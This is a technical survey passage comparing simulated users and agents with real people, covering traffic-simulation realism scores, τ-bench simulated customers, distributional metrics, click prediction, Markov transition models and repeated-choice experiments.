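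The overall score hides large differences between features. The winning entry averaged 0.494 on features of motion, 0.811 on interactions between road users and 0.919 on adherence to the map. *Advancing Multi-agent Traffic Simulation via R1-Style Reinforcement Fine-Tuning* (2025), the paper on SMART-R1, reports only 0.387 for speed. Pooling the time steps lowers the score even of a perfect copy, so this low score need not mean that the speeds are badly wrong.

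Cornelisse points out in *How to think about human-likeness in the age of autonomy* that collisions and leaving the road make up half of the total weight. Each counts at most once per run. On a cleaned set of scenes, copies of the recorded driving scored 0.82. Adding one false collision to each of the 32 runs reduced the score to 0.57, but adding a collision at every step of a single run hardly changed the original score.

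Errors in the recordings matter for the same reason. In 5,000 sampled scenes, Cornelisse found that 4.2% of the recorded paths included a collision and 16.3% left the road, and attributed the collisions almost entirely to mislabelled data. A simulation that copied these recordings but never collided or left the road scored 0.72, which would have placed it 35th of 36 on the leaderboard. A simulation can therefore gain points by reproducing errors in the recordings.

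Even with perfect recordings, the most realistic simulated driver would not always drive best. *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (2026) compares a model trained on 52 days of human driving with agents that learned mostly by driving among copies of themselves. The model trained on human driving had the higher Waymo realism score, 0.755 against 0.725, but it collided more often and completed fewer of its tasks.

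## How simulated users differ from real users across a conversation or a session

A *simulated user* is a language model that plays the part of a person so that an AI agent can be tested in conversation. In the benchmark τ-bench, a language model plays a customer, following a short brief such as returning an air purifier. The agent asks questions, looks up orders and changes a database, and it passes if the database ends in the expected state.

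The simulated customer is therefore part of the test, and an unrealistic one distorts the agent's score. Suppose an agent succeeds with 90% of customers who give their order number unasked and with 50% of those who don't. If one in five real customers gives it unasked, the agent succeeds with 58% of them, but it scores 90% with a simulated customer who always gives it.

### People in place of the simulated customer

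Zhou and colleagues measured this distortion by having people play the customer while keeping the agent (GPT-5.2), the tasks and the scoring the same. They recruited 451 people online in the United States to cover 165 airline and retail tasks, with three people on each task. They then ran the same tasks with 31 language models as the customer.

The agent succeeded in 63.6% of tasks when people played the customer. It did better with most general-purpose models in that role, reaching 77.8% with the most favourable ones. It did worse than with people when the customer was one of four models trained specially to imitate users or human conversation. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to those models' trouble following a complex brief, not to greater realism.

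The simulated customers differed from people in four ways:

- **Style.** 29.0% of people's messages had three words or fewer, compared with 1.0% of GPT-4o's. GPT-4o was polite in 49.0% of its messages and people in 15.3%.
- **Information.** UserLM-8b, one of the specially trained models, gave 4.8 identifiers (order numbers, email addresses and the like) per message, while people gave 2.6.
- **Clarification.** GPT-4o sounded unsure in 14.6% of its messages, twice the human rate. UserLM-8b rarely sounded unsure, and it sounded certain ten times as often as people.
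- **Reaction to errors.** People used more accusing language. GPT-4o changed its request or tried another approach in 19.1% of its messages, compared with 8.4% for people.

To score each feature, the researchers divide twice the smaller rate by the sum of the two rates. GPT-4o's score for politeness is 2 × 15.3 / (49.0 + 15.3), or 48 out of 100, and its score for short messages is 7. Averaging over the features of each kind gives these results:

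| | People against other people | Best of 31 models | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Style | 87.4 | 60.8 | 31.5 |
| Information | 97.9 | 88.9 | 84.4 |
| Clarification | 88.0 | 83.1 | 74.6 |
| Reaction to errors | 93.5 | 88.1 | 72.4 |

No model is best in every row, and newer models were not reliably more lifelike. On an overall index that also covers task outcomes and satisfaction ratings, Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 74.7 and the much newer Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 61.7, while people scored 92.7 when compared with each other.

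Most of these features are averages over messages. As with pooled action frequencies, the same average can come from a few customers who are always polite or from many who are occasionally polite. The reaction scores also count matching words anywhere in a conversation, whether or not the agent had just made a mistake.

Zhou and colleagues argue that cooperative customers create an "easy mode" for the agent. This is plausible, but the study doesn't isolate the cause. Its participants were also acting from a brief, and a person who forgets part of it can leave the database in the wrong state even if the agent did everything it was asked. The scoring is also rough, since participants judged 70.6% of the officially failed conversations successful. The benchmark scores do differ by 14 points (63.6% versus 77.8%), but some of that gap may come from people's mistakes rather than their impatience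 or vagueness.

Overall success rates can also match even when the rates on easy and hard tasks differ. Suppose people succeed in 90% of easy tasks and 40% of hard ones, while a simulated customer succeeds in 80% and 50%. With equal numbers of easy and hard tasks, both average 65%. Zhou and colleagues therefore sort tasks into five levels of difficulty and average the absolute gaps in success rate across levels, weighting each level by its number of tasks. In this example, the result is 0.10.

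They adapted this measure from *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026), which tested about 360 people in 1,440 sessions on the retail tasks of τ-bench. That study also found that success rates with simulated users poorly predict success rates with people. It focused mainly on differences between demographic groups, which a single human average hides. A simulated customer could match the average and still represent some groups poorly.

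Asking the model to behave more like a person did not fix the problem. Zhou and colleagues told GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, vary its tone, express doubt and show frustration after errors. Its share of polite messages fell from 44% to 28%, closer to people's 11%. But its share of unsure messages rose from 7% to 13%, further from people's 6%, and the average gap in success rates grew from 0.18 to 0.29. This was a test of one prompt on 50 tasks, so another prompt might work better.

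### How plausible messages make an unlifelike conversation

In one of the retail tasks, the customer wants to return an air purifier. The person and GPT-4o both began by asking for the return, and the agent asked each of them for a name, a ZIP code and, if possible, an order number.

The person typed only a name and a ZIP code. The agent couldn't find the account, so the person tried a user ID. When the agent later asked which order it was, the person wasn't sure. GPT-4o gave the same name and ZIP code in a full sentence and added that it didn't remember the order number. The agent found the order at once. In a single message, GPT-4o then confirmed the order, asked to return only the purifier, requested the refund through PayPal and thanked the agent. GPT-4o needed three turns, and the person needed eight.

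Some of this difference is luck, because the agent's search failed for one customer and worked for the other with the same details. But a real customer could have written any one of GPT-4o's messages, and only the conversation as a whole is unusual. Suppose that at each of four points in a conversation, 30% of people volunteer a detail before the agent asks for it, regardless of what they did earlier. Then fewer than 1% of people volunteer all four details (0.3⁴ is about 0.008). A simulated customer that always volunteers all four therefore has conversations that are rare among people, even though none of its messages is odd on its own.

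### Comparing whole populations of users

Measuring how often real users behave in each way takes many conversations. *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (Mehri, Laban and colleagues, 2026) uses 5,000 coding and 5,000 writing conversations from WildChat, a collection of real people's conversations with ChatGPT. The researchers used a language model to infer each person's goal, then had each of 24 simulated users pursue the same goals with another AI assistant.

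The comparison has three steps:

1. A language model describes the user's behaviour in each conversation, including how they make requests, respond to answers, supply background and write.
2. A second model turns each description into a list of numbers, and an algorithm sorts the descriptions into 500 clusters of similar behaviour.
3. The researchers compare the shares of real and simulated conversations in each cluster, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence in both directions and the Jensen–Shannon divergence, the square of the distance defined earlier.

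The Kullback–Leibler divergence between the behaviour of real and simulated users depends on the direction in which it is measured. It is large in one direction when simulated users lack behaviours that real users show, and in the other when simulated users show behaviours that real users lack.

The method needs the descriptions. When Mehri and colleagues compared the raw text instead, every simulated user looked close to real users because the conversations shared topics and vocabulary. The clusters also made sense to people. Given two descriptions from one cluster and one from another, 15 annotators picked out the odd one 86.7% of the time.

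As a baseline, the researchers paired each real conversation with another person's conversation about a similar goal. The Jensen–Shannon divergence between these two groups of people was 0.028 for coding and 0.020 for writing.

| Jensen–Shannon divergence from real users | Coding | Writing |
|---|---|---|
| Other real users | 0.028 | 0.020 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.246 | 0.466 |
| HumanLM-opinion | 0.247 | 0.531 |
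| GPT-5.4 | 0.248 | 0.479 |
| UserLM-8b | 0.349 | 0.411 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.427 | 0.613 |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 0.608 | 0.660 |

UserLM-8b's lead on writing calls for caution because its training data overlapped with the test conversations. HumanLM-opinion's result is more striking: a small model trained to simulate people, it did as well on coding as the best large models.

A simple classifier could tell real users from simulated ones by their descriptions at least 90.9% of the time for every simulator. By the bound in the previous section, the total variation distance between the two sets of descriptions is at least 0.82. Part of this gap may come from the difference in assistants, because the real users talked to ChatGPT and the simulated ones to Qwen3.5, which is newer, and people may write differently when the answers are better. The baseline can't measure this effect because both of its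 groups came from WildChat.

When Gemini 3.1 Pro simulated users in coding conversations, it left out some real user behaviours, such as terse, businesslike messages and direct orders, and added others that real users didn't show, such as greetings, farewells and enthusiastic thanks.

Choosing one of two simulators at random for each conversation somewhat narrowed the gap between simulated and real users. Mixing Gemini 3.1 Pro with GPT-5.4 lowered the divergence on coding from 0.246 to 0.226, still eight times the human baseline. Mixing helped when the two models behaved differently from each other. Adding Claude Haiku 4.5 to Gemma 4 31B, which behaves similarly but is more lifelike, gave a worse result than Gemma alone. A mixture can add variety between conversations, but it doesn't make any single conversation more lifelike.

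### Dialogue acts, session shape and responses to errors

Zhou, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents*, studied longer tasks in which users and agents build things such as apps, games and documents. They used simulated users to replay 351 real sessions, then compared the simulated users with the real ones on four measures, each scored from 0 to 100.

*Dialogue-act overlap* starts with a language model that labels each message after the opening request with its purpose, such as reporting a bug, asking for a refinement or telling the agent to proceed. The score adds up, over all purposes, the smaller of the real and simulated shares:

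$$S_{\text{act}}=100\sum_a \min\big(p_a^{\text{sim}},\,p_a^{\text{real}}\big)$$

The overlap is 100 times one minus the total variation distance between real and simulated users' pooled frequencies of message types. If real users' messages are 40% refinements, 40% bug reports and 20% approvals, and simulated users' are 30%, 20% and 50%, adding the smaller share of each type gives an overlap of 30 + 20 + 20 = 70. The order of messages does not affect the overlap.

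*Interaction dynamics* compares simulated and real users on five averages: words per message, messages per session, variety of vocabulary, and the shares of messages that contain a question or code. The score for each average is the smaller value divided by the larger, as a percentage. Simulated users based on the model Terra put code in their messages 3.46 times as often as real users, which scores 29. If the other four averages matched perfectly, the overall score would still be 86.

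That score understates how much Terra's extra code matters. In one session, a person who wanted a crosshair overlay for a video game complained in plain language that its colour wasn't updating. In the replay, Terra identified the faulty line of code and explained how to fix it, so the agent had less debugging to do than it would have had with a real user.

*Outcome sensitivity* measures Δ, how much more often users respond negatively after an error by the agent than after other turns. The score starts at 100 and loses half a point for every percentage point by which the simulated users' Δ differs from the real users'. If real users respond negatively 80% of the time after errors and 50% of the time otherwise, their Δ is 30 percentage points. Simulated users who respond negatively 50% of the time in both cases have a Δ of 0, and they score 85 even though they ignore errors. A high score is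 therefore weak evidence that simulated users react to errors as real users do.

The remaining measure compares how much of the important information comes from the user and how much from the agent. It can detect a simulated user who does part of the agent's work or withholds information a real user would supply.

The researchers then tested the measures by altering simulated users in ten ways and checking whether the scores fell. The alterations included telling users to approve broken work, stop early or state every requirement in the first two messages. Telling them to approve broken work lowered the dialogue-act overlap by 10.6 points, and making them state their requirements early lowered it by 6.8. But stopping early raised it by 18.0 points. The unaltered simulated users had talked for longer than real ones, so shortening their sessions made the population look more lifelike.

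Mixed populations exposed a similar weakness. When half of the simulated users approved broken work, the overlap was usually higher than when none did, probably because the unaltered users approved too little work. A mix of two kinds of unrealistic user can therefore look realistic on average. The same could happen when researchers mix simulators to narrow the gap with real users, so they also need to check individual conversations.

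Zhou, Hsu and colleagues therefore also check whether each replay keeps the original user's goal, requirements and manner. With these checks and a test of how users rank agents, their set of measures detected all ten alterations, while the behavioural index from the τ-bench study detected none. The comparison somewhat favours the new set, because a set counted as detecting an alteration if any one of its scores fell reliably. The new set contains many scores, whereas the older index was entered as a single number and was designed for customer service. The alterations were also hard for people to notice. Human raters who were shown pairs of replays picked the altered one 56% of the time, compared with 50% expected from guessing.

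### Shopping: predicting the next click

*Can LLM Agents Simulate Multi-Turn Human Behavior?* (Lu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) used records of shoppers' clicks instead of messages. The data covered 31,865 Amazon sessions, with 230,965 actions by 3,526 people. In a teacher-forced test, models had to produce each shopper's next action given the real actions before it.

Models given only a prompt did badly. DeepSeek-R1 was right 11.86% of the time and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 11.69%. Newer models may do better.

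A prediction counted only if it matched the person's action exactly, including the product clicked or the words typed into the search box. This can make a model look less human than it is. As with the form that people complete in any order, even a perfect copy of the shoppers would often make a different choice from the person it was predicting. People also make typing errors that they might not repeat. The models read a stripped-down text version of each page, while shoppers saw pictures and layout. Lu and colleagues acknowledge these problems but did not measure how well one shopper would predict another, so nobody knows how close 12% is to the best possible score.

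The score is a poor guide to how well a model would simulate whole sessions. Sessions average 7.2 actions, and 86% of them end with the shopper closing the browser without buying. The test skips the first action, so a rule that always predicts "close the browser" would be right about once in 6.2 predictions in those sessions. Overall, it would score roughly 14%, more than any of the prompted models, even though every session it generated would consist of one search followed by closing the browser.

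People searched 2.82 times per session on average and seldom used filters, whereas the prompted models kept to their initial search, filtered too much and bought too often. Lu and colleagues suggest that this is because agents are trained and tested on completing tasks, so leaving without buying looks like failure.

Further training on real sessions raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, from 4.25% to 16.67%. Adding a reason for each action, invented by another language model, raised it to 17.26%. The model's mix of actions also became more like people's. The trained model closed the browser at more of the right moments and revised searches as people do. After a shopper typed "tee conector", it predicted a new search with the spelling corrected, whereas Claude clicked on a product.

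These results still relied on recorded histories. The model could correct the typing error because a person had made it. Even the study's "session outcome" score covers only the model's prediction of the last action, given the real session up to that point. A free-running test, in which the trained model produces the whole session, is needed to show whether it would make such errors itself or stop at a realistic time.

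### Three months on a video platform

A single session also leaves out the events that led to it. *Towards Real-world Human Behavior Simulation* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) introduced OmniBehavior, a benchmark based on three months of activity by 200 users of the Chinese video platform Kuaishou. It contains 2.12 million interactions of 22 kinds, including watching videos, commenting on live streams, searching, buying and talking to customer service.

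The researchers examined 180 purchases and similar events, using a language model to find the earlier steps that had led to each and checking the results by hand. In 81.8% of cases, the steps spanned more than one part of the platform, and in over 60% they went back more than three days. In one case, a search for the brand Xiaomi was linked to a purchase 12 days later. The search didn't necessarily cause the purchase, but a benchmark made of single shopping sessions could not include both events.

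In the test, a model receives a user's profile, their history and a new situation, such as a particular video, and predicts everything the user does there. The best model, Claude Opus 4.5, scored 44.55 overall. Longer histories did not reliably help once the input exceeded 32,000 tokens, so the models made poor use of the early events the benchmark was designed to include.

The models predicted likes, purchases and other actions more often than the real users took them. The simulated users were also more alike than the real users, who were clearly distinct, and were too polite to stand in for dissatisfied customers. Chen and colleagues call the result a "positive average person". They chose the 200 users by clustering the platform's users and taking the most central user from each cluster. This sample covers many kinds of people but gives rare kinds the same weight as common ones. The benchmark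 can therefore show that simulated users are too alike, but its averages don't describe the platform's typical user.

### Do step scores and session scores rank simulators alike?

The τ-bench study offers partial evidence on whether simulated customers that score well on their messages also produce agent success rates close to those with people. It scored all 31 simulated customers on both. If we average the four behaviour scores in its full results, the rank correlation between the two measures is only about 0.13. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had the smallest gap in success rates, 0.081, which is as small as the gap between groups of people, but its average behaviour score was third from the bottom.

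The results from the replayed work sessions were similar. The researchers had simulated users react to nine agents, ranked the agents by how satisfied the simulated users seemed, and compared that ranking with one based on real users' reactions. Scores run from 0 to 100.

| Simulated user | Ranks agents as people do | Matches the population | Keeps to the individual user |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimulatorArena | 57 | 79 | 74 |
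| Sonnet 5, with user profile | 47 | 87 | 83 |
| Terra, with user profile | 42 | 73 | 84 |
| Luna, with user profile | 40 | 72 | 78 |
| τ²-bench | 33 | 82 | 74 |
| MIMESIS-9B | 27 | 82 | 61 |

A different simulator scores best in each column. Based on its rank correlation with real users, SimulatorArena put about 30 of the 36 pairs of agents in the right order. Sonnet 5 behaved more like the users but ordered about 26 pairs correctly. With only six simulators and nine agents, small differences in these rankings may be due to chance.

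Results also change between tasks. HumanLM-opinion nearly matched the best simulators of coding users in the study by Mehri and colleagues, but in another study it ranked last of 31 at simulating τ-bench customers. The studies differed in both their tasks and their measures, and either could explain the contrasting results.

None of these studies tested the same simulated users both on predicting a real person's next message and on holding whole conversations of their own, although Chi and colleagues made the equivalent comparison for agents on computer tasks. The message scores in the τ-bench study come from free conversations, so they are not teacher-forced. Even so, the choice of score changes which simulator looks best. A developer who wanted simulated customers that write like people would choose DeepSeek-V3.1, which had the highest average behaviour score, while one who wanted realistic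 success rates would choose Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

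## Markov models: testing how choices depend on what came before

A *Markov model* gives the probability of each next action given the last action or last few actions, so it keeps some information about order. A researcher can use it to see, for example, that people usually read on after opening a search result while an agent usually searches again. Counts of clicks or message types ignore order, and an alignment score reflects order but doesn't show which choices made two runs differ.

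The *order* of a Markov model is the number of previous actions it uses. In a first-order model, only the last action matters:

$$P(a_{t+1}\mid a_1,\dots,a_t)=P(a_{t+1}\mid a_t)$$

A *transition table* lists these probabilities, with a row for each previous action and a column for each next one. Every row adds up to 1. An order-0 model contains only the pooled action frequencies.

### Estimating the table from runs

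To estimate the row for an action, we count what people did next each time they took it, then divide each count by the row's total. *Detecting Memory and Structure in Human Navigation Patterns Using Markov Chain Models* (Singer, Helic and colleagues, 2014) shows that these shares make the recorded runs as probable as possible. The ten kettle shoppers opened a product page 12 times, because two of them opened two pages. They added the kettle 10 times and went back twice, so the row for "open" contains 10/12 and 2/12.

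| Last action | open | filter | back | add | pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| search | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| filter | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| open | 0 | 0 | 0.17 | 0.83 | 0 |
| back | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| add | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The agent always opened a page after searching and always added the kettle after opening a page. People varied only in what they did after these two actions, so the agent's table differs from theirs in the rows for "search" and "open".

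Even in this small example, the first-order table only approximates the shoppers' behaviour. If we generate runs from it, the most common route has a probability of 0.7 × 10/12, or 0.58, although only half the shoppers took it. About 7% of the generated runs follow routes that nobody took, such as going back twice, because the table doesn't record whether a shopper has already gone back.

*Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026), which fits Markov models to the runs of AI agents, adds 1 to every count so that a transition that never occurred in the data doesn't get a probability of zero. When a row has few counts, this changes its estimates a lot. The kettle agent opened a page ten times and added the kettle every time. Adding 1 to the count for each of the shop's six actions lowers the estimated probability of adding from 1 to 11/16, or 0.69. The correction also pulls people's rows towards equal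 probabilities, so it can hide a difference between people and the agent.

The rows can represent something other than the player's own last action. For the programmed rock-paper-scissors players that copied their opponent, the useful rows represent the opponent's last move.

### Testing whether two tables differ

Suppose people and an agent choose repeatedly between A and B, with these counts:

| | People: A next | People: B next | Agent: A next | Agent: B next |
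|---|---|---|---|---|
| After A | 60 | 40 | 40 | 60 |
| After B | 40 | 60 | 60 | 40 |

People and the agent both choose A in 100 of the 200 choices, so their pooled frequencies are identical. But people repeat their last choice 60% of the time, and the agent 40%. Streaks of the same choice therefore last an average of 2.5 steps for people (1/0.4) and 1.7 for the agent (1/0.6).

To test the difference, we start by assuming that a single table describes both. After A, people and the agent together chose A 100 times and B 100 times, so the shared table would give each a probability of 0.5. People and the agent each made 100 choices after A, so we would expect 50 A's and 50 B's from each. All four counts are off by 10. The chi-square statistic adds up the squared differences divided by the expected counts:

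$$\chi^2=4\times\frac{10^2}{50}=8$$

The row for B also gives 8, for a total of 16. With *s* groups and *m* actions, the test has (*s* − 1)*m*(*m* − 1) degrees of freedom, here 1 × 2 × 1 = 2. If people and the agent shared one table, a total of 16 or more would occur about three times in 10,000 (*p* ≈ 0.0003).

The test comes from *Statistical Inference about Markov Chains* (Anderson and Goodman, 1957). *Panels and Time Series Analysis* (Anderson, 1976) traces the approach to a 1940 survey in Ohio, in which interviewers asked the same voters every month from May to October which party they intended to vote for. The test assumes that runs are independent, that everyone in a group follows the same table, that the table stays the same throughout a run, and that only the last action matters. It also needs either many runs or long ones. *Exact goodness-of-fit tests for Markov chains* (2013) reports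 that the usual chi-square approximation often fails when data are scarce, and uses simulation to check whether a Markov model fits.

### Why pooling people can mislead

*Variational Markov chain mixtures with automatic component selection* (2024) calls the assumption that everyone shares the same table of transition probabilities "rarely stated yet fundamental". The assumption is reasonable for simulations from a fixed model, and so for repeated runs of an agent with the same model and harness, but less so for people, who vary more.

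For example, the counts in the A-and-B test could come from ten people who made 21 choices each, which gives 20 transitions per person. Three people always chose A, three always chose B, and four alternated. The agent's counts could come from ten runs of the same length: two in which it always chose A, two in which it always chose B, and six in which it alternated. The chi-square statistic is still 16, but the data show only that six out of ten people repeated their choices and that the agent did so in four out of ten runs. If people and the agent were equally likely to repeat, a gap at least this large would arise by chance about two times in three (*p* = 0.66 by Fisher's exact test).

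The chi-square test is unreliable here because it treats each of the 200 choices as new evidence, even though a person's later choices add little to what we learn from the first few. A safer method is to shuffle whole runs between people and the agent many times and count how often the shuffled groups differ at least as much as the real ones. If people contributed several runs each, all of a person's runs should stay together in each shuffle.

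### Choosing the order

A higher-order model can capture a longer memory, but it needs far more data. With *m* actions, a table of order *k* has *m*^*k* rows. Three actions give 3 rows at order 1, 9 at order 2, 27 at order 3 and 81 at order 4. Each row has two free probabilities, so the order-4 table has 162. A thousand recorded choices would average only about 12 per row, and many rows would probably have none.

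A higher order always fits the recorded runs at least as well as a lower one, even when there is nothing to find. Singer and colleagues generated clicks completely at random among 26 states, and the fit still improved with every increase in order. Researchers therefore use criteria that penalise extra probabilities. Two common ones are

$$\mathrm{AIC}=-2\ln L+2q,\qquad \mathrm{BIC}=-2\ln L+q\ln n$$

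where *L* is the probability of the recorded runs under the fitted model, *q* is the number of free probabilities and *n* is the number of choices. Lower values are better. With two actions, *q* is 2 at order 1 and 4 at order 2. If moving to order 2 raises ln *L* by 3, the first term falls by 6. AIC adds a penalty of 4 and so prefers order 2. With 200 choices, BIC adds 10.6 and prefers order 1. AIC can choose too high an order however much data there is, while BIC finds the right order with enough data but is unreliable with little. Another option is cross-validation, which fits each model to some of the runs and checks how well it predicts the others.

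Singer and colleagues applied these methods to the Wikigame, in which players try to get from one Wikipedia article to another by clicking links. The data covered 360,417 articles and 10.8 million page visits, and the criteria favoured order 0, which ignores even the current page. Players' choices must depend on the current page, since they can only click the links on it. Singer and colleagues suggest that the data were too sparse to show this dependence. When they replaced the articles with 25 broad topics, most of the methods favoured order 2. For visits to a news site with 17 categories of page, most favoured order 3.

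The chosen order depends on behaviour, but also on the amount of data and how coarsely the researcher defines the states. With 1,000 runs from an agent and 50 from people, the chosen order may be higher for the agent even if both behave identically. It is better to fit both at the same order and with similar amounts of data.

A first-order table sometimes predicts nearly as well as a second-order one. *Taxi* (2026) sorted the steps of AI agents inspecting flagged code into 29 behaviours. On new runs, knowing the current behaviour reduced the uncertainty about the next from about 4.2 bits to 3.3. Knowing the previous behaviour as well reduced it by at most another 0.02 bits. The remaining 3.3 bits equal the uncertainty of choosing among about ten equally likely behaviours. Some of that uncertainty may be real randomness, and some may come from details that the 29 labels leave out.

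### Long memory or different people?

A mix of people who each follow a simple rule can look like one group with a long memory. Among the ten people choosing between A and B, anyone who has just chosen A twice will choose A again, while anyone who has just chosen B and then A will choose B. A second-order table predicts every choice, so it would score better on the criteria than a first-order one. But nobody in the group needs to remember two choices. The choice before last improves the prediction only because it shows which kind of person is choosing.

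*Higher-Order DeepTrails* (2023) points out that an earlier first-order method can't distinguish longer memory from a mixture of groups, such as tourists and locals moving around a city. Economists and statisticians have faced the same problem with accidents. People who have had one may be more likely to have another because the first changed them, or because they were always accident-prone. *Heterogeneity and State Dependence* credits Bates and Neyman with showing in 1951 that researchers need individuals' histories to tell these explanations apart.

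An agent's memory is easier to test than a person's because a researcher can give the agent two histories that end in the same action but differ earlier, and see whether its next choice changes.

People pursuing a goal can also appear to be relying on memory. Singer and colleagues conclude from the Wikipedia games that a player's next topic depends on the previous two. But players had different target articles, and their earlier clicks contain clues about those targets. Players who considered only the current page and their target when choosing each link could therefore produce the same pattern.

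In *Dynamic signatures of collective knowledge through navigation in a network*, Bertics, Chrastil and Carlson (2026) studied 70,770 games of Wikispeedia, a similar game on a smaller set of articles. They simulated players who chose each link on an article as often as people had, but with no memory and no target. These simulated players only partly reproduced how human paths split and came together. Bertics and colleagues conclude that some of the structure in human navigation extends across several clicks. That structure could again come from memory, from the targets or from both.

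### Changes during a run and hidden states

A single table also misses changes in behaviour during a run. Suppose people repeat their last choice 80% of the time in the first half of a game and 40% in the second, while an agent repeats 60% of the time throughout. The two pooled tables can be identical. Separate tables for early and late steps would show the difference. Anderson gives a chi-square test of whether a table stays constant over time.

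Such changes do occur in agents. *Agentic Search in the Wild* (Ning, Long and colleagues, 2026) analysed 14.44 million search requests from AI agents. In fact-finding sessions, the agents repeated queries exactly or almost exactly more often as the session went on. The study did not include people, so it doesn't show whether human searchers do this too.

Splitting runs into early and late steps works less well when people change at different times. A *hidden Markov model* assumes that a person is always in one of a few states that we can't observe. Each state has its own action probabilities, and the person moves between states according to a transition table. For example, a player might choose A half the time while exploring and 95% of the time once settled, with a 5% chance of settling at each step. Two A's in a row are weak evidence of which state the player is in, but after ten in a row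 the player has almost certainly settled. The next choice therefore depends on a long history, but with two hidden states and three actions the model needs only 7 free probabilities, compared with 162 for a table of order 4.

The main drawback of hidden Markov models is that the states have to be inferred. The fitting procedure estimates them together with the probabilities and can give different answers from different starting values. The states may also not correspond to anything in a person's mind. If a researcher fits people and agents separately, "state 1" may mean something different in each model. Fitting one model to all the runs avoids this and lets the researcher compare how long people and agents spend in each state. Hidden Markov models are most useful when runs are long, behaviour comes in phases, and the model predicts new runs better than a simple table does. For shopping sessions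 of about seven clicks, separate tables for early and late steps are probably enough.

### Moving between screens in a music app

*Same Outcomes, Different Journeys* (Movin, Hauff and colleagues, 2026) used transition tables to compare people with an agent in the Spotify app. Ten tasks required several searches or steps of reasoning, such as playing a song by the actress who had sung with both Robbie Williams and Luke Evans. Thirty-nine participants each tried up to four tasks, making 150 attempts in total. The agent, AppAgent running on GPT-5, tried each task five times.

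GPT-5 could answer seven of the ten tasks without using the app, so the researchers told it to act as though it knew nothing about music and to find everything in the app. They excluded 11 of its 50 runs for breaking this rule. In the remaining 39 runs, the agent succeeded 56.4% of the time, compared with 53.3% for human participants. It used a median of 11 actions, while participants used 18.

The agent's first search queries were also similar to people's. On a scale where 1 means identical text, the average similarity was 0.58 between the agent and a participant and 0.57 between two participants.

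However, the agent moved between screens differently. From a playlist, it went to an artist's page 83% of the time. Participants did so 32% of the time and more often went to the player (50%). From a podcast's page, the agent returned to search 76% of the time, while participants did so 27% of the time and usually opened an episode instead (67%). Once on the search screen, the agent stayed there on its next step 48% of the time. Movin and colleagues describe the agent as centred on search and the participants as more exploratory. This fits a finding in *Comparing Semantic Navigation in Humans and Large Language Models* (2026) that, in a different task, people's sequences of items were less predictable and moved further in meaning at each step than those of three language models.

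Movin and colleagues also compared lists of the agent's and the participants' most common transitions. They used *Jaccard overlap*, the number of transitions on both lists divided by the number on at least one. Two top-10 lists that share seven transitions contain 13 distinct transitions in total, so their overlap is 7/13, or about 0.54.

| Overlap between agent and participants | Top 10 transitions | Top 20 transitions |
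|---|---|---|
| All tasks pooled | 0.54 | 0.54 |
| Calculated for each task, then averaged | 0.44 | 0.29 |

The researchers interpret this as a shared set of main routes, with more differences among the rarer transitions of particular tasks. But the low figure of 0.29 may partly reflect a lack of data. It covers eight tasks, with four or five agent runs each. At 11 actions per run, that is roughly 50 transitions per task, so the last few places in the agent's top 20 may depend on transitions that happened only once or twice.

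The large differences between individual rows are more convincing, but the paper doesn't report how many visits each percentage is based on or test whether the differences could be due to chance. *Reproducible Social Structure Emerges From Free-Form Interaction Among LLM Agents* (2026), a study of simulated societies of agents, took the simple precautions of leaving out any starting state with fewer than 20 visits and estimating the table separately for each of ten simulated worlds to see how much the results varied.

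Some of the agent's reliance on search may also come from its instructions. Under the prompt, the agent's only option when information wasn't visible was to search for it and navigate to it in the app. Participants could use what they already knew. When the task mentioned a Netflix series about chess, some of them searched for "queens gambit", while the agent searched for terms such as "chess netflix".

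A first-order table also can't show why the agent left a podcast's page for search so often. People who have found the right podcast will usually open an episode, while people who have opened the wrong one may search again. If the agent opened the wrong podcast more often, its row for podcast pages would differ from people's even if it reacted to right and wrong podcasts as they did. Separate rows for right and wrong podcasts would show whether the agent opened the wrong podcast more often or reacted differently once it had opened one.

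## Repeated games and learning tasks: similar averages, different rules

In many psychology experiments, players face the same choice for dozens or hundreds of rounds. Because the steps are well defined and similar situations recur often, researchers can compare people and agents on their average behaviour and on the rules they follow, meaning how the next choice depends on what has happened so far.

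Different rules can produce the same average. Suppose pairs of players repeatedly choose whether to cooperate or defect. One kind of player cooperates 30% of the time whatever the partner does. Another kind cooperates 65% of the time after the partner cooperated and 15% of the time after the partner defected. If players of the second kind meet each other, their long-run cooperation rate *x* satisfies *x* = 0.65*x* + 0.15(1 − *x*), so *x* is also 0.3. But if we pair each player with someone who always cooperates, the first kind still cooperates 30% of the time and the second kind 65%.

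### Choosing between two options 100 times

Horowitz and Plonsky (2025), in *LLM Agents Display Human Biases but Exhibit Distinct Learning Patterns*, gave four tasks to 110 people and to two small models from 2024, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 1.5 Flash. In each task, a player chose between options A and B 100 times without knowing the odds, and after every choice saw what both options had paid. Each person did one task. Each model did every task 40 times as an ordinary chat and 40 times with a full list of past results in each prompt.

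| Task | A pays | B pays | People choosing B | Gemini, chat | Gemini, list | GPT, chat | GPT, list |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 (90%) or −10 (10%) | 71% | 85% | 74% | 82% | 90% |
| 2 | 0 | −1 (90%) or 10 (10%) | 28% | 14% | 16% | 49% | 33% |
| 3 | 6 or 0 | 8 or 0, at the same times as A | 91% | 67% | 96% | 59% | 77% |
| 4 | 6 or 0 | 9 or 0, when A pays nothing | 65% | 50% | 61% | 51% | 53% |

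These averages show the same biases in people and models. In Task 1, option B loses 0.1 points per trial on average, yet people and models mostly chose it, as though the rare loss hardly counted. In Task 2, B gains 0.1 points per trial on average, but they chose it less than half the time. In Task 3, the better option never gives fewer points than the other, and they chose it more often than they chose the better option in Task 4.

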